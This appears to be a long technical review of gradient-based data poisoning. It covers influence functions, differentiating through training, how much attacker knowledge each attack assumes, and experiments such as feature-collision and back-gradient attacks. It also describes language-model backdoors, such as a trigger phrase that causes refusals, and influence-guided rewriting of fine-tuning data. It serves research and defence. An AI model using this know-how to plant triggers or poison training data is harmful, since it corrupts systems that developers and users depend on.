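# Gradient-based data poisoning and the access it assumes in closed training pipelines

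## What gradient-based poisoning is and what access it assumes

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the resulting machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed two years later.

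In gradient-based poisoning, the attacker calculates the poisoned examples instead of writing them by hand. The attacker uses derivatives of a model's loss, which are also used in ordinary training, to estimate how a change in the data would change the trained model. This requires detailed information about the victim, meaning either the party that trains on the poisoned data or the model it trains. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that many researchers assume they know the victim's training procedure so that they can test whether a poison works. An outsider may have little of this information about a company's private training process.

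### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. A large language model has billions of them. The architecture specifies how many layers the formula has, what each one computes and how they connect. Someone who has only the architecture has the formula without the values of its parameters.

Training fills in the blanks. A loss function turns the network's mistakes into a single number, which is high when, say, an image classifier gives a low probability to the correct label. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way downhill, then repeats:

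$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here *t* counts the steps and η is the learning rate, which sets their length. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, drawn in random order, and most developers use an optimiser such as Adam, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. Every example in a batch contributes to the gradient and so affects all later parameter values. A poisoner can differentiate with respect to the data, which the trainer holds fixed while differentiating with respect to the parameters.

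### What the attacker wants

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, divides poisoning attacks by their aim. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to get one or a few chosen inputs wrong. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker wants one particular bag to pass as safe, and the system appears to work well until that bag arrives.

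A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that refuses any request containing a certain phrase and answers everything else normally. A backdoor attacker usually has to tamper with the training data and then insert the trigger when the model is used. The second step is unnecessary if the trigger is something users already write, a case the paper includes in its definition.

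Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls an availability attack, lowers the model's overall accuracy. Developers can usually detect it by monitoring ordinary performance metrics. It is also much harder to achieve with a few poisoned examples than making the model misclassify a single image, so ranking attacks by strength makes sense only when they have the same aim.

### The bilevel problem

The attacker chooses data, the victim's training finds parameters that fit the data, and those parameters decide whether the attack has worked. Mathematicians call an optimisation problem with another one inside it a bilevel problem. Write *D* for the clean training examples, *P* for the poison and $\mathcal{C}$ for the poisons the attacker is able to use. Then the attacker solves

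$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\, D \cup P)$$

The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the model does what the attacker wants. The training loss $L_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary loss that the victim, unaware of the poisoning, minimises on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Only the adversarial loss depends on the attacker's aim. For a targeted attack, it is the loss on the target image with the attacker's label in place of the true one. For a backdoor, it is an average over many inputs that carry the trigger. For an indiscriminate attack, it is the negative of the loss on clean test examples, which the attacker tries to maximise.

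The set $\mathcal{C}$, which matters as much as the two losses, defines the poison budget (the number or share of examples the attacker may control) and often limits how far each one may differ from a natural example. Geiping and colleagues usually allow changes to less than 1% of the training images, each too slight to change how a person would label the image. The result is a clean-label poison, whose label still looks correct. They also point out that an attacker without such limits would insert the target image with the wrong label, which requires no derivatives. Optimisation is worth the computation when the attacker can't use that simpler method, or when the budget is so small that the choice of examples matters. Muhamed and colleagues study that choice on its own. With 900 candidate examples and a budget of nine, there are about 10²¹ possible poison sets, far too many to try.

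The formula simplifies real training by assuming that the victim's model reaches a minimum of the training loss. Simple models such as support vector machines or logistic regression have in effect only one minimum, which helps explain why researchers could solve the problem directly for them. A deep network has many sets of parameters that fit its data about equally well, and where a run ends depends on its starting parameters and every training step. So θ*(*P*) has to stand for the endpoint of one particular run, and the attacker needs the derivative of that endpoint's behaviour with respect to the training data, which is called a metagradient.

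In 2020 Geiping and colleagues called direct optimisation of this kind intractable for deep networks, since it means differentiating through the whole of training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that computes exact metagradients for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps. The method repeats the training run several times, which most outsiders still could not do at the scale of the largest commercial models. Each repetition must match the original, so the method fixes the order of the data and every other source of randomness. An attacker with enough computing power could now compute the metagradients, but would need to know the details of the training run to repeat it.

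### What an exact solution requires

An attacker who wanted to reproduce the victim's run would have to know nine things about it.

1. The architecture. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, re-ran several image attacks under altered conditions. One backdoor attack succeeded 69% of the time against the small network of its original tests and as little as 18% of the time against a ResNet-18, a more widely used design.
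2. The loss, including any penalty terms that the developer adds to keep parameters small.
3. The starting parameters. Training from scratch begins with random numbers. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on new data, begins with that model's parameters, and these may be public.
4. The other training data. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, warn that an attacker who holds only part of the data may exploit gaps that the victim's full set does not have, and so overestimate the attack. Poisons also interact with one another: two that work well singly may be redundant together.
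5. The optimiser and its schedule, meaning the rule that turns gradients into steps and the plan for the learning rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues found models trained with stochastic gradient descent much harder to poison than models trained with Adam, on which the inventors of two of the attacks had run all their tests.
6. The order of the data and its augmentation, which is the random cropping or flipping of images during training. Under a training set-up with augmentation, the success of those two attacks fell from 92% to 51% and from 88% to 19%.
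7. The tokeniser, which cuts text into the numbered pieces a language model reads, or whatever other preprocessing stands between the raw example and the network. Makers of security software often keep this part secret on purpose.
8. Filtering and deduplication. An example that the developer discards before training has no effect, and if the developer merges near-identical copies, a hundred of them may count as one.
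9. Later training stages. A developer commonly trains a language model on a large body of text and then trains it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. The parameters that matter to the attacker are those at the very end.

An attacker can do without some of these by accepting an approximation. For instance, calculating gradients at one already trained model removes the need to follow the victim's run step by step. The effect the attacker predicts then differs from the effect the victim's training produces, and the size of the difference has to be determined by experiment. The figures from Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that it can be large even when the victim only follows standard practice.

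### Levels of access

Researchers classify attackers by what they know. The common reference is the NIST taxonomy AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). Its March 2025 edition is still current in December 2026. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption but defends it as a way to test systems against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the internals but may be able to query the finished model. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters, or the model and its parameters but not the training data.

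These terms fit poisoning less neatly than they fit attacks on a finished model. Someone trying to fool an existing classifier works with fixed parameters, while a poisoner acts before the final parameters exist and changes what they will be. White-box access for a poisoner therefore has to mean access to the architecture, the loss, the starting parameters and the training procedure. When a company publishes a trained model but keeps its data and training code private, outsiders gain a good stand-in for the company's next model. They do not gain white-box access to the run that produced the published model, and they could not poison that run anyway because it is over.

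Muhamed and colleagues add a category that the NIST scheme lacks, the oracle-only attacker. This attacker submits a set of poisons and receives a score from testing a model trained with them, but sees no gradients, activations (the network's intermediate values) or parameters. This is less than white-box access but still substantial, because each score comes from a complete fine-tuning run on the clean data plus the chosen poison, and their method uses a few hundred such scores. An ordinary black-box attacker can query the victim's finished model but cannot order a new training run on the same data.

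Authors use the labels inconsistently. The gray-box attacker of Geiping and colleagues knows the architecture but not the starting parameters, the batches or the augmentation. Zheng and Li use the term in nearly the same way in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*. They consider the assumption mild, arguing that few architectures reach high accuracy and that even a random guess may be close to the right one. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), a study of privacy attacks, assumes a grey-box attacker who knows the pretrained model, the fine-tuning method and the size of the dataset, and also has similar data, which is nearly the reverse of what Geiping and colleagues mean.

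The same attack can also go by different names. An attacker who cannot see the victim's model may craft poisons on a surrogate model and hope they transfer, meaning that they also work on the victim's model. NIST classifies this attack as gray-box, while Cinà and colleagues classify it as black-box but note that the attacker needs partial knowledge of the data or the model. Suciu and colleagues had already complained in 2018 that earlier work used "black-box" both for an attacker who knew exactly which features the classifier used and for one who had only the raw data.

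*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) assumes "white-box access to a proxy model", which is the phrase most likely to mislead. The attacker has the proxy's architecture and parameters and a representative sample of the training data, but needs no access to the victim's model. Anyone can have white-box access to a model they trained themselves. A label's meaning for a real attack depends on which of the nine items it covers and whether the attacker knows them about the victim's model or a substitute.

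### Knowing the pipeline and getting data into it

None of the nine items concerns how a poisoned example reaches the training set. NIST treats control of training data as a capability and lists it separately from knowledge. Suciu and colleagues make the same distinction in their FAIL model (features, algorithm, instances, leverage). The first three describe what the attacker knows, and leverage describes what the attacker can modify. Other work does not keep the two separate. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classifies training-time attacks as gray-box because they exploit limited control over data sources, although control of a source gives the attacker no knowledge of how the victim trains.

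The two can come apart completely. Suciu and colleagues describe a commercial malware detector with a publicly known architecture, private data collected from customers' machines and a mixture of known and undisclosed features. The author of a malicious program may well get a file into the training set of such a product, but engineers at the company decide its label, and most of the pipeline stays out of sight. An employee with permission to read the training code and no permission to change the data is in the opposite position. (An attacker who controls the training procedure itself is a different case again. Fendley and colleagues call that model poisoning, and such an attacker has no need to estimate what the victim's training will do.)

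A closed training pipeline is one whose data, code, settings and parameters are not public. Closure limits what outsiders can read, but it does much less to stop them from adding to the training data, because developers still collect text and images from the open web. NIST notes that an attacker with modest funds could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. That access may be enough for an attacker who writes poisoned examples by hand, but a gradient-based attacker also needs the nine items or workable substitutes for them.

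Whether the extra requirement matters depends first on whether gradient-based attacks are the strongest kind of poisoning. NIST writes that access to a system's data, code or parameters may be crucial for "stronger white-box attacks", and in principle more knowledge cannot hurt, since an attacker can ignore it. But gradients do not necessarily lead to the best poison. A gradient describes small changes near one point, most practical methods only approximate it, and optimisation may add little where the attacker can insert mislabelled examples outright. The second question is how many of the nine items someone outside a closed pipeline can learn, guess or replace with a surrogate, and how much of the attack's success remains after the replacement.

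## Theory: calculating how a training example changes the trained model

A poisoned example affects the attacker's goal only through the parameters that training produces. To improve the example, the attacker has to calculate how those parameters would respond if the example changed a little. The attacker can calculate this exactly either by assuming the model has reached a minimum of its training loss or by following the training run step by step.

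Consider a single poison with input *x* and a fixed label, and write ℓ(*x*; θ) for its loss. The chain rule splits the attacker's gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{adv}} = \left(\frac{d\theta^*}{dx}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)$$

The second factor is an ordinary gradient, which any machine-learning library can compute. The first is harder to compute. It is a table with a row for every parameter and a column for every number in *x*, and each entry is the rate at which that parameter would change with that number.

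### Differentiating the optimality condition

At a minimum, the training loss has zero slope in every direction:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(\theta^*(x),\, x\big) = 0$$

The same must hold after the attacker changes *x* slightly and the victim trains again, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to *x* is also zero. The input *x* enters that expression directly, through the poison's own loss, and indirectly, through the parameters:

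$$\nabla_x \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x; \theta^*) + H\, \frac{d\theta^*}{dx} = 0$$

Here *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the response gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dx} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x; \theta^*)$$

The mixed derivative on the right measures how the gradient of the poison's loss with respect to the parameters changes when *x* changes. The inverse Hessian converts that change in gradient into a change in the trained parameters. The same change in gradient moves the parameters much further where the training loss is almost flat than where it curves sharply, because sharp curvature means that even a small move would noticeably raise the loss on the other training examples.

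The attacker puts this expression into the chain rule, moves *x* a short way in the direction that helps the attack, brings it back if it has left the permitted set $\mathcal{C}$, retrains the model and repeats. This way of calculating the derivative is called implicit differentiation because it doesn't require an explicit formula for θ*.

### A worked example

The smallest useful case has one parameter. A victim fits the line *y* = θ*x* by least squares, minimising half the sum of the squared errors, to the clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2) and a poison at (1, 0). The clean points alone would give θ = 1. With the poison,

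$$\theta^* = \frac{1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 0}{1^2 + 2^2 + 1^2} = \frac{5}{6}$$

The Hessian is the denominator, 6. The poison's loss is ½(θ*x*)², its slope in θ is θ*x*², and the derivative of that slope with respect to *x* is 2θ*x*, or 5/3. The response is therefore

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dx} = -\frac{1}{6} \cdot \frac{5}{3} = -\frac{5}{18}$$

Suppose the attacker wants to raise the loss at the test point (1, 1). That loss is ½(θ − 1)², about 0.014, and its slope in θ is −1/6. Multiplying this by the slope of θ in *x* gives the attacker's gradient, 5/108, or about 0.046. The gradient is positive, so increasing *x* raises the test loss. If the attacker moves the poison to *x* = 2 and the victim retrains, θ falls to 5/9 and the test loss rises to 0.099, about seven times its earlier value. A straight-line estimate from the gradient would have predicted 0.060. The gradient gave the right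 direction but underestimated the increase, which is why attackers take short steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

Now suppose that the attacker has slightly wrong clean data, (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8). The same calculation gives θ = 0.8, a response of −4/15 and an attacker's gradient of about 0.053. The gradient is 15% too large but has the correct sign, so the attacker still moves the poison to 2, and the victim's test loss still rises to 0.099. Attacks from a surrogate model rely on this tolerance for error, which is easier to achieve in one dimension. Here the attacker only has to choose whether to raise or lower a single number, whereas an image has thousands of pixels, so the gradient can be wrong in many more directions.

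In this example, an undisclosed preprocessing rule weakens the attack more than inaccurate data does. Suppose that the victim trusts its own two points but filters outside contributions, raising any *x* below 0 to 0 and lowering any *x* above 1 to 1. The poison is already at the upper limit, and with its label held at 0, the gradient points beyond that limit, so the attacker cannot follow it. An attacker who does not know about the filter submits *x* = 2, expects a test loss of 0.099 and gets 0.014.

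### The cost of the Hessian

The Hessian of a model with *p* parameters has *p*² entries, so a network with 450,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, has a Hessian with about 200 billion entries. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimate that forming and inverting the Hessian takes about *np*² + *p*³ operations for *n* training examples.

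Attackers avoid building the table because they need only the product of the inverse Hessian with one vector, the gradient of the adversarial loss. They can find this product by solving the linear equation *Hv* = ∇L_adv with an iterative method such as conjugate gradients. Each iteration multiplies the Hessian by a trial vector. For one training example, that multiplication takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient, since it amounts to comparing gradients at two nearby settings of the parameters. A pass through the whole dataset thus takes on the order of *np* operations. Koh and Liang also tested a version that samples one training example per iteration, and it was accurate on a simple classifier before it had sampled all 55,000 examples.

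This makes the calculation practical, but it still assumes that the slope is zero at the end of training. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) points out that the gradient becomes imprecise if the victim's training stops too early. Developers of neural networks routinely stop training before reaching a minimum.

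### Differentiating through the training steps

The alternative makes no assumption about where training ends. Write $L_t$ for the loss on the batch at step *t*, and $r_t$ for the response of the parameters at that step, $d\theta_t/dx$. Differentiating the gradient-descent update with respect to *x* gives a rule for carrying the response forward:

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, r_t \;-\; \eta_t\, b_t\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x; \theta_t)$$

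$H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss, and $b_t$ is the poison's weight in the batch, which is zero when the poison is absent. The first term carries forward the poison's effects from earlier steps, shrinking or enlarging them according to the curvature. The last term adds its direct effect at the current step. The response starts at zero if the poison doesn't affect the starting parameters. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of recursion for changes to a training example's weight instead of its input.

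In the worked example, suppose the victim starts at θ = 0 and uses all three points at every step, with a learning rate of 0.1. After three steps, θ is 0.78 and the response is −0.18. After five steps, the response is −0.254. With further training it converges to −5/18, or about −0.278, which is the value from implicit differentiation, so the two methods agree once training has converged. If the victim stops after three steps, however, the implicit formula gives −0.26, but the true response is −0.18.

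The forward rule is expensive when the poison has many numbers, because each needs its own column of responses. A small greyscale digit has 784 pixels. Attackers therefore apply the chain rule in reverse. They start with the gradient of the adversarial loss at the final parameters, $v_T = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_T)$, and work back to the beginning:

$$v_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, v_{t+1}$$

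$$\nabla_x L_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t\, b_t\, \big[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x; \theta_t)\big]^{\top} v_{t+1}$$

One backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel at once. Each step again needs only Hessian-vector products, so the time grows in proportion to the number of training steps. Memory is the obstacle, because the calculation uses the parameters from every training step, and storing them takes one full copy of the model per step.

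Back-gradient optimisation, which Muñoz-González and colleagues adapted from work on tuning training settings, reduces the storage needed by running training in reverse. At each step the attacker adds back approximately what gradient descent subtracted, to recover the earlier parameters from the later ones. The method also works on a shortened run, and the attacks in the paper used between 60 and 200 training iterations. The metagradient method of Engstrom and colleagues solves the storage problem at much larger scale. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the computation it requires as comparable to that of training itself.

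### Where each item of knowledge enters

The two calculations use the nine items of knowledge about a training run in different ways.

| Item | Implicit differentiation | Differentiation through the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Every factor | Every step |
| Loss and penalties | Every factor | Every step |
| Starting parameters | Absent if there is only one minimum | First step, and so every later one |
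| Other training data | Hessian and position of the minimum | Gradient and Hessian of each batch |
| Optimiser and schedule | Absent | Form and length of each update |
| Order and augmentation | Order absent; augmentation changes the loss | Contents of each batch |
| Tokeniser or preprocessing | Mixed derivative | Mixed derivative |
| Filtering and deduplication | Permitted poisons and final dataset | Permitted poisons and contents of each batch |
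| Later training stages | Outside the formula, which covers one stage | Further steps to differentiate through |

Implicit differentiation does not use the starting parameters, the optimiser or the data order, because it assumes a single minimum that any competent training run will reach. Deep networks have many minima, and which one a run reaches can depend on all three.

Differentiating through the training steps requires a record of the run as well as a description of it. Even approximate versions use several checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training), as *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes. A published final model does not include these checkpoints. The attacker can produce checkpoints by training a surrogate model, but they record the surrogate's run rather than the target model's.

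### The attacks of 2012 and 2017

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) used the optimality condition to attack support vector machines, which suit this method well. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only the training points on the margin or on its wrong side affect the boundary's position. As long as moving the poison slightly does not change which points those are, the solution varies smoothly and the attacker can differentiate it.

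The attack began with a copy of an image from the class under attack, labeled as the other class. Gradient ascent then changed the copy's pixels to increase the classifier's loss. The tests used pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs shown, a single poison raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, a much larger increase than the wrong label alone caused. Results varied widely between random samples of training images.

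The attacker in these tests knew the learning algorithm and the training data, and controlled the poison's label. Biggio and colleagues say that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic and suggest using a surrogate sample instead. They also list the need to control the label as an important practical limitation. They had to limit how far the poison could move, because with a linear classifier the loss can keep rising as the poison moves away from the ordinary data. The finished poisons were visibly altered. The foot of a 7, for example, had straightened until it resembled a 1.

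Koh and Liang brought the calculation to neural networks by way of the influence function, an older tool from statistics. It estimates what would happen if a training example *z* counted slightly more in the training loss. For the loss at a test point, the estimate is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*)$$

This formula is the attacker's gradient with the example's ordinary gradient in place of the mixed derivative. Removing an example corresponds to reducing its weight to zero. In the worked example, the formula predicts that deleting the poison would move θ from 0.833 to 0.972, and retraining gives exactly 1. An attacker can also estimate the effect of replacing one example with another by subtracting one influence from the other. This estimate does not require continuous inputs, so it could in principle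 apply to text, where Rosser and colleagues later used influence functions.

Koh and Liang tested their attack on Inception v3, a large image classifier, after retraining only its top layer on 1,800 images to distinguish dogs from fish. The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they searched for an invisible change to one training image that would make the retrained model misclassify the test image, recalculating the change and retraining the model up to 100 times. They succeeded for 57% of these test images by altering one training image, for 77% by altering two and for all but one by altering ten. In a separate test, one altered training image caused errors on 16 of 30 photographs of one dog.

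These figures are high partly because of the set-up. Freezing every layer but the top one turns the problem into logistic regression on fixed features, so the theory's assumption of a single minimum holds. The attacker also knew the frozen network and the training set exactly. The pixel changes were tiny, but they moved the images a long way in the network's internal features, which Koh and Liang thought might make the attack detectable. They also expected the attack to become harder with more training data.

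Muñoz-González and colleagues were the first to poison all the layers of a neural network without a surrogate. Their back-gradient poisons substantially raised error rates on spam and ransomware data, with training sets of 100 examples. Poisons making up 15% of the spam training data raised the error rate to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a network with one small hidden layer. On handwritten digits, poisons making up less than 4% of the training data raised a linear classifier's error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

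Ten poisons only slightly increased the error of a deeper network, and the increase was not significant. This was a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, trained on 1,000 images to distinguish three digits. Under the same conditions, the attack raised a linear classifier's error rate from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. Poisons made for the linear classifier had no effect on the deep network, and poisons made for the deep network harmed the linear classifier no more than random flips did.

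The paper suggests that deep networks may be more resilient. But its experiment was small, with fewer than 1% poisons and five random samples, so the result could also mean that the optimisation failed to find good poisons. Later attackers often avoided the full calculation, for instance by using gradient matching, which compares training gradients at a fixed model.

### Why influence estimates lose accuracy in deep networks

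Koh and Liang checked their estimates against actual retraining. The match was close for logistic regression, and the correlation was 0.86 for a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. Basu, Pope and Feizi repeated the check on larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss fell from 0.95 in a small network to 0.24 in the much deeper ResNet-50. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

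Training settings also mattered. In a very small network, where the exact Hessian could be calculated, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. However, three of five networks trained on another image dataset did better without weight decay. The comparison also becomes unreliable at scale. On ImageNet, training for longer on the full dataset changed the loss of one test image by 0.68, which could easily exceed the effect of removing one training photograph.

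Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated the disagreement into five parts. Three accounted for most of it:

- The estimate describes retraining that starts from the finished model, whereas a fresh run starts from random parameters and may end at a different solution.
- Practitioners add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal, known as damping, so that they can invert it. This has the effect of holding the parameters near their current values.
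- The model has usually not converged, so retraining also includes the effect of further training on all the other examples.

The remaining two parts, treating the change as linear and solving the equation approximately, were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks tested. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead accurately estimate how the model would change if the example lost weight while the model's predictions stayed close to their present values. They argue this estimate is still useful for poisoning. It resembles the effect of a short period of fine-tuning more than that of training from scratch, so an attacker should expect better estimates when the victim starts from a model the attacker also has.

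Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, find that the main limit is how long training continues. They prove that even without a single minimum, the altered loss has a solution near the original one if the Hessian is invertible, but retraining is not guaranteed to reach it. The step-by-step recursion helps to explain why. In a direction where the loss curves downward, the factor (1 − η*h*), where *h* is the curvature, is greater than one, so a small difference between two runs grows at each step. The paper's upper bound on this divergence is exponential in the sum of the learning rates, and the divergence measured in two networks was also exponential.

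To test how this affects the estimates, they reduced the weight of individual training examples and continued training with the data in the same order. For BERT, a 2018 language model, influence scores were good predictors of the change in loss after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For an image network, the correlation started lower and declined steadily. A calculation at a single checkpoint is therefore a poor way to estimate the effect of a poison that appears early in the victim's training run, if that run is long.

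### Exact derivatives and randomness between runs

Differentiating through the whole training run removes much of this error. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) used the metagradient method to calculate influence exactly, then tested the predictions by deleting random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining. For an image network, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97 during instruction tuning, where the earlier methods did no better than chance.

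A difference in method may explain why these results seem to contradict the claim that influence fades even when training is deterministic. Schioppa and colleagues scored examples at one checkpoint, while Ilyas and Engstrom differentiated through every step of training. The second method requires a smooth training routine, meaning one in which small changes in the data cause only small changes in the derivative. Many standard routines are not smooth. Researchers can often modify a routine to make it smooth, but an attacker cannot make the victim do so.

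Ilyas and Engstrom also fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data. They show that if these are not fixed, the expected squared error of any prediction has two parts: the prediction's distance from the average outcome over many runs, and the variation between runs on identical data. A better method can reduce only the first. An outsider who knows the architecture and dataset perfectly, but not the random choices in a private run, still faces both. Averaging derivatives over several surrogate runs gives a good estimate of a poison's average effect, but the victim's own run may differ from the average.

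Mlodozeniec and colleagues count this variation as part of a training example's influence. They show that some examples mainly change how much outcomes vary between runs and have little effect on the mean. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate step-by-step differentiation when training is long enough, even if the loss has more than one minimum. This justifies using influence functions in deep learning better than their original derivation did, although step-by-step differentiation tended to work better in the paper's experiments.

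### Recent tests on language models

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the examples with high scores are the ones the model learned a behavior from. They trained small language models on a corpus with and without every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern, and kept the test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. They looked at the ten highest-scoring sentences for each case. With the best method, between 30% and 86% of these sentences contained the pattern, depending on the pattern. For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, the share was at most 35%.

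Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, such as those that mentioned only the city. But an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time for the pattern on which influence functions reached only 30%. The models were small and each came from a single training run, so the percentages may not carry over to large systems.

Another weakness is that influence functions may miss redundancy, as *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns. When several sentences teach the same thing, removing one changes nothing, and only removing all of them has an effect. Poisoners usually insert several examples, so adding up the individual scores can give the wrong estimate of their combined effect.

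An attacker may not need accurate predictions if the scores identify good examples to tamper with. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this in four open-weight language models during fine-tuning. It used influence functions to select the 2.5% of training examples that seemed most relevant to whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight, the changes that influence functions are meant to predict, had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples reliably shifted the behaviour in either direction, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

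In that experiment, the researchers used derivatives to choose which examples to rewrite and took the new answers from templates. The rewriting was overt, and the examples did not have to look natural afterward. Its effect depended on which end of the ranking the examples came from. Rewriting those that had seemed to make the model more likely to decline often produced a large early shift that faded as fine-tuning continued.

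## Experiments in which the attacker knows the whole pipeline

A poison is most likely to work when the attacker's calculation matches the victim's training. Researchers can arrange this by crafting the poisons and then training the victim's model themselves with the same settings. Their results estimate how much damage poisoning could do if the attacker knew all or nearly all of the victim's training setup.

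### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked the same kind of model as Koh and Liang, an Inception v3 network with only the last layer trained to distinguish dogs from fish. Koh and Liang's influence-function attack succeeded 57% of the time with one altered training image.

The frozen layers turn each image into 2,048 numbers, called its features, and the last layer classifies the image from those numbers alone. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label a particular fish, the target *t*, as a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, the base *b*, and changes its pixels slightly until its features nearly equal those of the fish. Writing *f*(*x*) for the features of an image *x*, the poison is

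$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\, \|x - b\|^2$$

The first term brings the poison's features close to the target's, and the second keeps the poison's pixels close to the base image. β sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker alternates between a gradient step that reduces the first term and a step back towards the base image.

A person who sees the poison image correctly labels it a dog. To fit that label, the last layer has to move its boundary between dogs and fish past the poison. The target has almost the same features, so it usually ends up on the dog side as well. The attacker needs the gradient of the features with respect to the pixels, but no derivative of the training process, because it is easy to predict how a single retrained layer will respond.

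Shafahi and colleagues tested this attack on 1,099 targets, using one poison for each, and it worked every time. The retrained models gave the wrong label with a median confidence of 99.6%, and their accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The attack still worked every time when they changed each pixel by at most two brightness levels out of 255, the limit Koh and Liang had used.

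The perfect score depends partly on the size of the training set. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues note that an attacker can't generally expect 100%. With many more examples than weights, the last layer might leave the poison misclassified and the decision boundary unchanged.

The attacker knew the network and its parameters but not the victim's training images. Shafahi and colleagues consider this realistic because many developers build classifiers on top of well-known public networks. Most of the decision boundary's movement happened in the first pass through the data, which suggests that the attacker need not know exactly how long the victim trains. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable against white-box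 models. The frozen layers are the part the attacker has to know precisely, because the poison and target images coincide only in that network's features.

The collision also disappears if the features change. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a small network already trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and this time the victim retrained every layer. A single poison failed because training on it corrected the flaw in the features that it exploited. The network adjusted its early layers so that the poison's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were.

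To keep the poison and the target together, the researchers made 50 poisons from different base images and laid a faint copy of the target over each. The model then labelled a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. An attack meant to get airplanes labelled as frogs succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and on 70% of those the clean model was least sure about. The victim in these tests still started from parameters the attacker knew, and feature collision fails when the victim trains from scratch.

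### How much poison a target requires

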